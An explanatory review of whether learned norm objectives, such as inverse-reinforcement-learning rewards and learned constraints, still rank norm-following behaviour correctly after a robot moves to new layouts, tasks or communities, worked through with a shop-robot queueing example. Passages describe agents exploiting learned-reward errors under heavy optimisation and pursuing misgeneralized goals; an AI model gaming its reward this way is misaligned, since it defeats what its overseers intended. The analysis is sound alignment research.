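# Do Learned Norm Objectives Generalize Beyond Their Training Environments?

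## Norm objectives and the kinds of transfer

A norm objective is a learned function that scores or restricts an artificial agent's behaviour by how well it fits a norm. A norm is a community's shared expectation about what people may, must or must not do, such as queueing at a counter or keeping quiet in a library. Members usually enforce it with disapproval or other sanctions. Engineers want norm objectives because an agent that learns only from success at its task will ignore any norm that does not affect that success. They build these objectives from human demonstrations, people's judgments of good and bad conduct, stories, or the sanctions that violators receive.

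Such data always comes from particular places and people, and the agent will often work somewhere else. A norm objective *transfers* if it still ranks norm-following behaviour above norm-breaking behaviour in the new setting. How likely this is depends a good deal on what differs between the two settings.

### A robot in a shop

Suppose a robot fetches goods in a shop and brings them to the counter. Its *state* at each moment consists of its own position, the positions of the shoppers, and what it is carrying. It chooses an *action*, such as moving one step or waiting. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, from the current state and action. They include how fast the robot brakes and how shoppers move around it. After each step, the robot receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, which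 in general assigns a probability to every action in every state.

Reinforcement learning is a trial-and-error search for the policy with the highest expected return. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines the return as the sum over time steps t of γ^t · R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). Here R is the reward, s and a are states and actions, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

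Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. For example, given recordings of shoppers who stand in line although they could walk straight to the counter, IRL might infer a reward function that penalises getting ahead of people who arrived earlier.

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) argue for keeping task and conduct separate rather than writing one reward that covers both. Their example is a post-office robot that earns reward for stamping forms and nothing for helping customers. The task designer can focus on the forms, while a separate component, in their case a classifier trained on text, can handle conduct.

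The bigger attraction is that a norm objective learned once might serve in every job and every branch where people queue, since the rule against cutting the queue holds whether the robot is fetching milk or batteries. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reports a general argument of this kind from Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL. He argues that a reward function should transfer better than a policy, because a slight change in the dynamics can make a learned policy useless while the preferences that produced it stay the same. The argument is persuasive, but it assumes that the learner recovered the preferences themselves and not something that happened to coincide with them in the recordings. Much of the trouble with norm objectives starts with that assumption.

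### Three ways of combining a norm with a task

The simplest combination is a weighted sum, R = R_task + w · R_norm, where R_task is the task reward, R_norm is the norm objective expressed as a number (a norm reward), and the weight w sets how much the norm reward counts. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a newcomer must work out the hidden norm of a simulated community, uses this form. It subtracts a fixed penalty from the task reward whenever the newcomer is sanctioned. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) also adds norm terms to a task reward, in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. An agent with the task reward alone did clearly worse than one with extra terms for principles such as predictability. Those terms were written by hand, so the comparison shows that norm terms can help but not whether learned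 ones would.

Adding the norm objective to the task reward lets a robot trade violations for task reward, and the penalty can be the wrong size. Suppose the shop robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 0.1 points for each step. Waiting 30 steps in the queue takes away 3 points, so the robot scores higher by cutting in if the penalty for that is 2, and by waiting if the penalty is 5. On a busy Saturday, the wait is 60 steps and takes away 6 points. The robot then scores higher by cutting in despite the penalty of 5, although the norm objective hasn't changed.

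Under a constraint, the agent maximises the task reward only among behaviours that break no norm, so no amount of reward can justify a violation. The scripted residents of *NormGym* follow this approach. Their route planner assigns an infinite penalty to any move that violates the norm, which removes the move from the search, so they obey the norm however long the queue is. But mistakes in the norm model matter more, because a model that wrongly flags the only aisle to the counter will stop all deliveries.

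In practice, a heavy penalty can act much like a constraint. Li and colleagues set theirs at 20 points, as much as a newcomer can earn from both of its goals together, so an ideal reward-maximiser never gains by taking a forbidden route over a permitted one to the same goals. The agents they trained were far from ideal. They used two designs of deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each action. Without penalties, the two designs scored 100.0% and 98.3% on task success in their training layout, but with penalties for violations and collisions they scored 10.7% and 16.0%. The penalised agents spent more than half of their steps waiting, which breaks few rules.

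*Policy shaping* reweights the probabilities of the agent's actions at each step without changing the reward. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) gives a general formula for it, which multiplies the probability that the agent's policy assigns to each action by the probability that a critic assigns to it, then rescales the products to add up to 1. A norm model could take the critic's place. If a robot's task policy gives 0.8 to slipping into a gap at the front of a queue and 0.2 to joining the end, and the norm model gives 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.08 and 0.18. After rescaling, the robot joins the end about 69% of the time.

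A blunter version comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, who annotated 25 text adventure games for the morality of the player's actions. Their agent had an estimated value Q(c, a) for action a in context c, and they replaced it with

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − k · 1[f(a) > τ],

where f(a) is a language model's score for how immoral the action is, τ is a threshold, and the bracket equals 1 when the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. They set k to 10, which was large enough to work as a ban. The severity-weighted count of immoral actions per episode fell from 3.13 to 1.90, with almost no loss of progress in the games. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each action that the model flagged gave 2.15. With perfect labels in place of the language model, policy shaping reached 0.13 and the reward penalty 1.26. The two methods ran at very different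 strengths, so the gap does not settle which mechanism is better. Hendrycks and colleagues also grant reward penalties one basic advantage: they can take account of what an action led to, whereas policy shaping judges it beforehand. "Move forward" is innocent or rude depending on who was standing there.

Al Nahian's group kept the norm model fixed and varied how it was built into the agent. In a simulated post office, agents trained on the task reward multiplied by a norm score took almost no helpful actions. The policy-shaped agent took many more, but earned only about 40% of the best observed task score. In a game about stopping a bank robbery, however, the agents with the modified reward kept almost exclusively to the norm-following path, while the policy-shaped agent did so less consistently. An agent's behavior in a new setting therefore depends on how the norm model is built into it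 as well as on the norm model itself, which matters when interpreting claims that a norm transferred.

### Five ways of moving the robot

Suppose the shop robot has learned from shoppers not to cut through a queue, and has learned it well. Its owner then changes something.

The smallest change is new states in the same shop. The recordings came from quiet weekday mornings, when three people stood in a straight line. On Saturday twenty people stand in a line that bends around the freezers, and the robot must decide whether the gap at the bend is part of the queue. The rule, the shop and the shoppers are the same, but the robot hasn't seen this arrangement before.

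A new task creates a different problem. The owner now wants the robot to mop the floor, which means passing in front of the people who are waiting. In every recording, anyone who got ahead of the line near the counter was taking somebody's turn. The robot takes nobody's turn when it mops, but a norm objective that penalises "being ahead of waiting people" would still keep it out of an area it is allowed to enter.

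When the layout or dynamics are new, the norm and the job stay the same but the physical setting changes. For example, another branch might have two counters and one shared line. A change in dynamics might be a polished floor, where the robot needs longer to stop and the distance it used to keep behind the last shopper is too short to prevent a collision.

*NormGym* tests new states and new layouts separately. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a café, watching the residents and the public sanctions that follow violations, and tries to infer an arbitrary norm, such as a queue that must run in a zigzag. It then faces new starting positions and goals, both in the same café and in an unfamiliar layout such as a grocery store. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, reached its goals without any violations in 55.3% of episodes in the café and 51.3% elsewhere. The better of the two DQN designs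 fell from 12.7% to 2.0%. One likely reason is that the language model kept its belief about the norm as a written statement, while the DQN had only weights fitted to one floor plan. But even without penalties, the DQN's task success dropped from 98.3% to 34.3% in new layouts, so the norm alone cannot explain the fall to 2.0%.

A learned norm objective can also fail in a new community because people there expect different behavior. In some shops, customers don't stand in line. They ask who is last, remember the answer and sit wherever there is a chair. A robot that learned about lines in another shop will see no line, drive to the counter and offend the people waiting, even though its norm objective may perfectly describe the first shop. New states, tasks and layouts don't change what the community expects, so better data or a better model could in principle close the gap. When the expectation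 itself changes, more recordings from the first shop would make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

Finally, some situations have no norm. For example, a customer might send the robot to hold her place while she keeps shopping, or ten robots with one item each might arrive ahead of three people. Shoppers may well have opinions about these cases, but they don't yet share an expectation, so there is no correct ranking for a norm objective to reproduce. Transfer as defined above does not apply, and the designer has to ask for something else from the agent.

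In practice, these changes tend to occur together when a robot is moved. A branch in another country has a different floor plan, busier Saturdays and different customs, so seeing a robot misbehave there is not enough to tell which difference was responsible.

### Two tests that can disagree

One way to check transfer is to test the norm model by itself on examples held back from training. For models that score behaviour, the usual measure is accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as how often the model ranks a pair of outputs in the same order as the true reward. For the robot, one would collect pairs of clips from the new shop, ask the shop's regular customers which clip in each pair is acceptable, and count how often the model agrees with them.

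The alternative is to train an agent against the norm model and watch what it does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. They point out that a sound reward can fail this test because the training algorithm optimised it poorly, and that a flawed reward can pass. For example, people might prefer the robot to join the end of the queue, tolerate it waiting by the door, and object to it pushing in. If the learned objective ranks joining first, pushing in second and waiting by the door last, the trained robot will join the queue and look well behaved. But at a branch where the queue is too narrow for robots, it will push in rather than wait by the door.

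Most of the direct evidence on how the two tests relate comes from language models trained on human preferences, where the "norm" is what raters like. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of deliberately flipped labels. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and measured how well the accuracy of the others predicted the quality of the policies trained on them. The rank correlation was 0.61 under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 0.75 under a milder method that picks the best of several candidate answers. Accuracy therefore helps predict policy quality, but reward models of similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

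This is partly because training pushes the agent towards whatever the model scores highly, including its mistakes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that light optimisation against a learned reward improved summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Similarly, a robot may learn to squeeze between the rope and the shelf, which no shopper in the recordings ever did and no held-out clip would show.

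*NormGym* gives an example closer to norms. Fine-tuning improved a small model's ability to judge whether another agent's move broke the local norm. Its accuracy on norms it had not trained on rose from 53.4% to 79.9%, but the rate at which it finished its own tasks without violations stayed at 0.0%. Good judgment did not by itself lead to good conduct in this case. The same model was both judge and actor, so the result doesn't show how a separate agent trained against those judgments would behave.

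### Wrong objective or wrong policy

When the robot cuts the queue in its new branch, either the norm objective or the policy may be at fault. The objective may score cutting as acceptable there, so the robot is doing what it was trained to do. Or the objective may still score cutting as badly as before, but the policy may have picked up some other aim during training that used to produce the same behaviour, such as following the nearest trolley. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralization when the agent pursues the wrong aim competently. Someone who knows the branch well enough to say what the score should be can distinguish the two failures by scoring the robot's behaviour with the norm objective, but not just by watching the robot. Further training in the new branch against the same objective can repair a bad policy, but if the objective is bad, that training makes the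 robot more effective at cutting the queue.

The DQN agents in *NormGym* had the correct objective, because their penalty came from the true norm. They still failed, and given how much time they spent waiting, incompetence explains more of the failure than a wrong goal does. Li and colleagues ran a more informative comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. It finished its tasks without violations in 44.0% of the café episodes when it had to infer the norm and in 90.7% when the experimenters told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm.

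## When a learned reward can be reused in another environment

Even perfect recordings of shoppers may not show which norm the shoppers follow, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any recording. Researchers usually address this by assuming that a demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, the *entropy* of the policy. Such a demonstrator picks better actions more often than worse ones and would act at random if the reward were zero, so a recording of an orderly queue rules out the zero reward. But many of the remaining rewards agree with the true one in the shop where the recordings were made and disagree with it elsewhere.

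### Potential shaping

Most of that family comes from *potential shaping*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole path, the gain from entering each state cancels the loss from leaving it one step later, so only the starting state's −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. This argument doesn't depend on the dynamics, so shaping preserves the ranking in any shop, as long as the agent computes the shaped reward from the state it actually reaches.

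Many IRL methods instead learn a reward r(s, a) for the state and action alone. The shaping term then has to use the average potential of the next state:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ in the training environment and the sum runs over all next states. The training dynamics are now part of the reward.

Suppose the shop robot stands at the entrance. It can turn left to the end of the queue or right to the front, where it would be pushing in. The true norm reward is −5 for being at the front out of turn and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The learned reward also contains a potential of 10 at the end of the queue, so turning left earns the robot 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. Moving on from the end of the queue loses it 10 points a step later, which discounting reduces to 9. The gain and loss cancel, so turning left is worth 0. Turning right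 is worth −4.5, so the robot joins the queue.

Another branch has the mirror-image layout, so turning left there leads to the front of the queue. The learned reward still gives 9 points for turning left, so pushing in is now worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 points and joining the queue is worth −9. The robot therefore pushes in, although its reward fitted the first branch perfectly.

One environment leaves a great deal of room for such errors. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an earlier result about an observer who knows the demonstrator's policy π exactly. The observer can choose any number v(s) for every state, and

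r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′)

is then a reward that fits the policy perfectly, where λ is the weight of the entropy bonus. In a shop with 100 states, that leaves 100 numbers free.

A reward that depends on the next state avoids this problem but has another. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the policy of this kind of noisy demonstrator determines the reward only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average for each action the same. For example, suppose stepping up close behind the last shopper leads to a bump one time in ten. A penalty of 10 for each bump and a penalty of 1 for every close step both subtract 1 point per close step on average, so shoppers would behave identically under either. On a polished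 floor where half of the close steps end in a bump, the first penalty averages 5 points per close step and the second still averages 1.

None of this matters in the training environment. Skalse and Abate prove that the learned reward ranks all policies there in the same order as the true reward, but they say they can't obtain similar guarantees once the environment changes. If the demonstrators always act optimally, with no noise, the recordings don't determine the ranking of policies even in the original environment, except in trivially small cases. For example, we can't tell from recordings of shoppers who always join the queue whether pushing in is worse than waiting by the door.

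### Disentangled rewards

In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues proposed adversarial IRL, a method meant to learn a *disentangled* reward, one that does not depend on the environment's dynamics. A reward is disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every member of the set, as restated in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024). The reward for turning left is not disentangled with respect to the two mirrored branches.

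Adversarial IRL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrators and a second model, the discriminator, to tell the policy's behaviour from theirs. The discriminator scores each step with

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb the shaping and leave g as the reward to reuse in the next environment. To make this work, Fu and colleagues restrict g to depend only on the state, so it cannot include a bonus for an action, such as 9 points for turning left. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and if the dynamics allow the sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next state to be separated into its two parts (a condition called decomposability), then g equals the true reward up to a constant.

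Restricting the reward to states is awkward for norms, because many norms concern how someone acts. A person who asks "may I?" before squeezing past a shopper and a person who squeezes past in silence start in the same state and may end in the same one. A state-only reward can distinguish the two cases only if the designer included in the state whether the person asked.

### Two shops that share a reward

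Instead of restricting the reward, one can watch people in a second environment. Suppose that shoppers in two branches have the same reward but face different dynamics, T¹ and T². The formula from Rolland and colleagues must then give the same answer in both:

λ log π¹(a|s) + v¹(s) − γ Σ T¹(s′|s, a)v¹(s′) = λ log π²(a|s) + v²(s) − γ Σ T²(s′|s, a)v²(s′).

With |S| states there are 2|S| unknown values, and one equation for each pair of state and action. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward does not change behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when this is the only degree of freedom, which means that the equations have rank 2|S| − 1 (the rank is the number of independent equations). An ordinary difference between the two environments can be enough. In a grid of 100 cells, the reward could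 be recovered up to a constant when the agent slipped to a random neighbouring cell 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other.

However, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward fully if the state includes something that nobody can influence, such as the weather. Shoppers can't stop the rain, so their behaviour can't show whether they mind it. This is often harmless, since the robot can't stop the rain either. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker test for such cases. A reward learned in two environments can safely be reused in a third exactly when watching a demonstrator in the third would not narrow the reward down further. They tried this in a grid where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. The reward was never fully identifiable, but after four demonstrators, each with a different mix of winds, further demonstrators did not narrow it down. An agent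 trained on the recovered reward behaved optimally under a mix of winds that none of the four had faced.

### A recovered reward with the wrong sign

All of this assumes that the observer knows each demonstrator's policy exactly, but in practice the observer has only recordings. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show what can then go wrong, using a small example with two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. State 1 could represent standing in line, and state 0 standing outside it. The demonstrators receive 1 point per step in state 1 and nothing in state 0, but the recovered reward is −1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0.

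| Environment | Probability that the next state is 0 | Result with the reversed reward |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0.75, whatever the agent does | Fits the demonstrators perfectly |
| Second training environment | 0.25, plus β after action 0 in state 0 | Misfit at most proportional to β |
| New environment | 1 after action 0 in state 0, otherwise 0 | Trained agent loses about 4.81 |

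In the first environment, the crowd determines where everyone ends up. No action is better than any other under either reward, so both rewards predict that people act at random. In the second, one action in one state makes a difference of size β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero, but when β is small, people have almost no reason to prefer one action to the other, and the reversed reward fits nearly as well as the true one.

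In the new environment the agent has a real choice. It can stay outside the line or join it for good, and with the reversed reward it stays outside about 96% of the time at each step. The loss of 4.81 compares with a best possible total of about 16.2, entropy bonus included. (The formula printed in the paper puts the choice in state 1 instead, but the figure of 4.81 matches the version in the table.)

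More recordings would eventually reveal the error. With β = 0.01, the true reward predicts that people outside the line choose action 1 in 50.2% of cases, and the reversed reward predicts 49.8%. Telling these apart with 97.5% reliability takes about 190,000 observed choices. With β = 0.75, the largest value the example allows, the predictions are 71% and 23%, and fewer than 20 choices are enough.

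### How different the training environments must be

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of difference. In each environment, the shaping terms that an observer can't detect form a flat space, like a line or a plane. The *principal angles* between two such spaces measure how far apart they point. The first angle is always zero, because a constant is undetectable everywhere, so the second angle, θ₂, is the informative one. Suppose the demonstrators in both environments come within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward. An agent trained on that reward, in any environment with the same states and actions, then falls short of the best possible score by at most

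ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem.

In the paper's analysis of the learning algorithm, ε̂ falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of demonstrations. If sin(θ₂/2) is half as large, the bound is four times as large, and it takes 16 times as many demonstrations to bring it back down. This is the best theoretical support for preferring varied places to longer recordings, but it rests on a very loose upper bound. With four actions and γ = 0.9, a single factor in the bound for the usual entropy bonus is 4¹², or about 17 million. The paper's experiment at least points the same way. It used demonstrations from grids with a north wind and an east wind. When these winds were stronger and θ₂ was larger, the recovered rewards carried over better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with scrambled controls.

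The effect of people's actions must differ between the environments. If β were exactly zero in the example, the crowd would put people outside the line 75% of the time in one shop and 25% of the time in the other. The shops would look very different, but θ₂ would be zero and the second shop would add no information.

A reward learned in a single environment can be reused in very similar ones. A second theorem bounds the loss in a new environment by a quantity that grows with the largest principal angle between the new environment and the old one. A norm reward learned in one branch should therefore still work with a slightly slower robot or a slightly slicker floor, if it fitted the original shoppers' behavior well.

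### A more optimistic result for adversarial IRL

Several groups have found that adversarial IRL transfers poorly in practice. Zhang and colleagues argue that the method is sound and the training algorithms are at fault. Their argument concerns state-only rewards with a discount factor γ close to 1. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy, and let I be the identity matrix. They claim that the reward transfers to all dynamics if P − I has rank |S| − 1. Because a learner usually can't observe P, Zhang and colleagues treat it as random and show that a large random P meets the condition with high probability.

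The condition can't be sufficient as stated, because the first environment in the two-state example meets it. Both rows of P there are (0.75, 0.25), so P − I has rank 1, as required. The true reward and the reversed reward both depend only on the state, but no observer could tell them apart, because the actions have no effect. The condition that Rolland and colleagues cite for recovering a state-only reward from one demonstrator does exclude this environment. It depends on the differences between the transition matrices of different actions, which are all zero in this case.

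A random matrix is also an unrealistic model of a shop, because in the basic version any state can follow any other, while a robot can only move to the next position along. Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to cases where some obstacles are known. Their practical advice may hold up better than the theorem. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh experience from the current policy, then training in the new environment with one that reuses old experience. They report significantly better transfer from this combination.

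### Choosing which places to watch

Besides demonstrating a task, people can compare two ways of behaving, correct the robot, or hit its emergency stop. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, ask how much each kind of feedback narrows down a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as distance to the goal. They prove that even unlimited feedback of every kind from one environment may not be enough to learn a reward that works in another. In the proof, they add to the true weights a component that doesn't affect any comparison possible in the first environment. If it does affect a comparison possible in a second environment, making the component large enough reverses that comparison.

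For example, suppose customers in one shop can't jump the queue without stepping over a rope. However many questions they answer about that shop, they may not reveal whether they object to jumping the queue or to stepping over the rope. Asking them about queue-jumping in a shop without a rope would distinguish the two.

Some environments are more informative than others, and feedback from a single informative one can be enough to learn a reward that works elsewhere. Larian and colleagues give an example of two small grids with the same true reward. A reward learned from feedback in the first grid works in both, but one learned from feedback in the second does not.

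They also tested a teaching method that first picks the environments whose feedback would rule out the most wrong rewards, then picks the most useful feedback within them. They built 50 grid layouts with one shared reward, held back ten for testing, and did the same in a game with pools of lava. They compared this method with a teacher that asked the same number of questions at random. The selective method lost nothing in the held-out plain grids and almost nothing in the lava grids, while random teaching did worse in both.

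The selective method also used fewer environments, averaging 4.3 against 5.2 with demonstrations in the plain grids and 12.0 against 15.0 with emergency stops in the lava grids. So the gain didn't come simply from adding environments. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of choosing environments from the effect of choosing questions, because the method does both. It also relies on a teacher who already knows the true reward, and anyone trying to find out a community's norm has no such teacher.

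The kind of feedback also mattered. With only five queries in one small grid, demonstrations narrowed the reward down most, since each one shows which action is preferred to all the others at every step. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down further than demonstrations did, because they can rank two bad options. Recordings of shoppers who always queue lack this information, and asking a few of those shoppers whether pushing in is worse than blocking the door may be easier than finding another shop.

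### What carries over to norms

Learning norms that apply in other shops usually requires recordings from more than one shop. Recordings from a single shop, however many there are, can't settle a question that never comes up there, although they may be enough for a nearly identical branch. The variety of places matters more than the number of recordings, provided the places differ in what people's actions lead to. Recordings from ten branches with the same layout and the same crowds are therefore little more useful for this purpose than recordings from one.

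Even this depends on assumptions that shops may not meet. The results for two environments require the same states and actions in both, which two real floor plans don't have. Larian and colleagues assume only that the environments share features, such as the number of people who arrived earlier and are still waiting. But a designer who knows to measure that number has already worked out much of the norm.

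The theory also requires knowing the environment's dynamics. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank is very sensitive to errors in estimated transition probabilities, and they give a margin of error within which the test is still valid. Estimating how a robot brakes is manageable, but in a shop the dynamics also include how other customers react to a queue-jumper. If shoppers queue mainly because they dislike being glared at, IRL should find a reward that penalizes being glared at, and a robot with that reward may jump the queue wherever people don't glare.

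Another assumption is that people choose by the entropy formula. Rolland and colleagues concede that real people don't follow this idealised model. Skalse and Abate list some known departures, such as sensitivity to risk and discounting the future in a way that doesn't fit a constant γ, and they cite evidence that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Watching people in more shops won't remove these errors if the observer uses the same wrong model in all of them.

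Even if recovery succeeds completely, it yields the shoppers' whole reward, including their wish to get home with the milk. Isolating the norm reward requires subtracting the task part, and the theorems don't provide a way to do this. The leftover constant is harmless if the process runs forever, but it can cause problems here because the robot's job ends when it delivers the goods. If the norm reward includes a stray 0.2 points per step and the robot loses 0.1 points per step, it gains a net 0.1 points for every extra step it takes before delivery.

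For norms, the most important assumption is that everyone observed has the same reward. The theorems assume that the dynamics vary while the reward stays fixed, but real shops that differ more in layout, crowding and clientele are also more likely to differ in their norms, so looking for informative variety can bring in people who follow a different rule. If customers in one shop stand in line and those in another keep their order by asking "who's last?", there may be no single reward that explains both, and a learner forced to produce one will return a compromise that neither shop follows. A poor joint fit would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show whether the norms differ, the assumed dynamics are wrong, or people don't choose the way the model assumes.

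## What happens to a learned norm when the task changes

The theorems about reusing rewards keep the reward fixed and vary the dynamics. When an owner gives the shop robot a new job, the task reward changes instead, while the floor, the queue and the customers stay the same. The norm against cutting in also stays the same, but the robot may now gain far more by breaking it than any shopper in the recordings could.

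### What a refused shortcut reveals

Suppose cutting the queue would save each shopper time worth 3 points, and every shopper in the recordings waits. A penalty of 5 points for cutting in explains their behaviour, since 3 − 5 is negative, but so does a penalty of 3.1, 50 or infinity. The recordings show that the penalty is at least 3 points, but they don't set an upper limit.

An IRL algorithm still has to return a specific penalty for cutting in. If it returns 5 points and the owner then has the robot deliver hot meals, which makes the shortcut worth 8 points, the robot gains 3 points on every delivery by cutting in.

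Only violations could show an upper limit on the penalty. If shoppers started cutting in line once it saved them 20 points, the penalty would have to be about 20, but a community that consistently follows its norm never provides this evidence.

Noise in people's choices helps an observer infer the penalty, but only a little. Under the entropy formula, with a weight of 1 on the bonus, a shopper who faces a penalty of p cuts in with probability 1/(1 + e^(p−3)), which is 12% for a penalty of 5, 0.7% for 8 and 0.09% for 10. An observer who sees no violations can reject a penalty of 5 with 95% confidence after 24 recordings, but needs about 450 to reject 8 and 3,300 to reject 10. Watching people in a hurry takes far fewer recordings. Under a penalty of 5, a shopper who could save 8 points by cutting in would wait less than 5% of the time, so an observer can reject that penalty after seeing one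 such shopper wait.

### Penalties and constraints in a new task

A constraint would keep the robot in the queue on the meal deliveries too. But it would make the robot wait while carrying a defibrillator to a customer who has collapsed at the counter, even though everyone in the queue would want it to go first. A penalty would let the robot skip the queue with the defibrillator if the task reward were large enough, but it would also let the robot skip the queue with a catering order that had the same reward.

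Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference between a constraint and a penalty with a shortest-path problem in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The shortest path goes through a state s_c and earns 10 points. The demonstrators always take the second shortest, which avoids s_c and earns 9. A learner can explain this choice with a constraint that forbids s_c, or with a penalty of 1 + η on s_c, where η is any positive number. With η = 0.5, the penalty reduces the shortest path's value to 8.5 points, so the agent takes the longer path, as the demonstrators did. In a new environment, the longer path earns only 9 − 2η, which is 8 points. The agent with the penalty now goes through s_c, while the agent with the constraint still avoids it.

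Liu and colleagues conclude that penalties and constraints involve different assumptions when applied to new environments. A penalty implies that people would trade the norm against the task at a fixed rate, and a constraint implies that they wouldn't trade it at all. The demonstrations fit both assumptions. In this example, the constraint gives the right answer only if s_c is off limits. If the demonstrators avoided s_c because of a 1.2-point penalty, they would go through it in the new environment, where doing so gives 8.8 points rather than 8, and the agent with the constraint would be wrong to avoid it.

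In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared learned penalties with learned constraints in four small grids with forbidden cells. Reaching the goal was worth 1 point in the original grids and 2, 7, 7 and 15 points in the new versions. The agent moved at random 5% of the time in the original grids and 10% in the new ones. The learned penalties led to violations in the new versions. With the learned constraints, violations fell to about zero and the agents scored as high as an expert that knew the true constraint.

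The lower-bound argument predicts this result. When later rewards are discounted, making the goal worth seven times as much also multiplies the value of each saved step by seven, while the penalty stays at a size that suited the old goal. However, the constraints took more data to learn. In Yue and colleagues' upper bounds, learning a constraint takes 1/(1 − γ)² times as many samples as learning a penalty, which is 100 times as many when γ is 0.9.

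They also prove that a learned hard constraint stays effective in the new environment, but only for actions that would have earned more reward than the expert's choice in both environments. This restriction comes from how constraint learners work. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots through language, follows the usual rule. It simulates random control inputs and keeps the trajectories that score better than the demonstrator's on the cost function. Each of these must violate some constraint, because otherwise an optimal demonstrator would have chosen it.

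A learner that forbids only what it must to explain the recordings will miss any prohibition that people had no reason to break. No shopper in the recordings had a reason to walk behind the counter, and none did, so the learner doesn't forbid it. If the robot's new job is to take empty boxes to the storeroom, the shortest route may lead behind the counter. Switching from a penalty to a constraint determines how much a violation counts, but the designer still doesn't know whether the learner has found all the violations.

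The guarantee also does not hold for soft constraints, which allow a limited expected amount of violation. Yue and colleagues still prefer them to penalties because they work better when the task reward changes.

### Giving a constraint to another robot

An earlier experiment applied a learned constraint to new robot bodies as well as a new task. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) started with the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving away from its starting point. Moving backwards is easier for the Ant than moving forwards, so they forbade every position more than 3 units behind the start. They then trained a neural network to predict which states and actions were allowed, using demonstrations by an agent that obeyed this rule.

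The researchers then gave the learned constraint to two other robots. One was an Ant with two disabled legs. The other, called Point, had a different body and was rewarded for circling the starting point at a distance of 10 units, a path that would cross the forbidden area. On average over five training runs, both robots performed as well as experts given the true constraint.

Two simpler methods failed this test. Their agents broke no rules, but they earned less than an agent that ignored the constraint, even though any violation ended the episode. Anwar and colleagues infer that the learned constraints forbade too much. On the original Ant, one of the two methods had matched the successful method in reward and violations, so a test on the old task would not have shown that its constraint was useless on the new one.

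A learned constraint can easily forbid too much when all the demonstrations come from one task. For example, if every demonstration shows shoppers fetching milk, a constraint that bans everything except their route explains their behaviour perfectly. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) proposes pooling demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. Shoppers on other errands walk through other parts of the shop, so their demonstrations show that the norm allows people there too.

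The Ant experiment is much simpler than learning a social norm. The forbidden area was a region of space, and the demonstrator was an agent trained to follow the rule. To transfer the constraint to Point, the researchers had to retrain it on the Ant's position alone, because the two bodies had little else in common. This worked because they already knew the rule concerned where the robot was and not, for example, how it held its legs.

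### Separating the norm from the task

The bound of 3 points depended on knowing that a shopper gains 3 points by cutting in. Liu and colleagues point out that most constraint learners also assume that the observer knows the demonstrators' task reward. Nobody knows this reward for real shoppers. Someone who waits patiently may care about the norm or may not be in a hurry.

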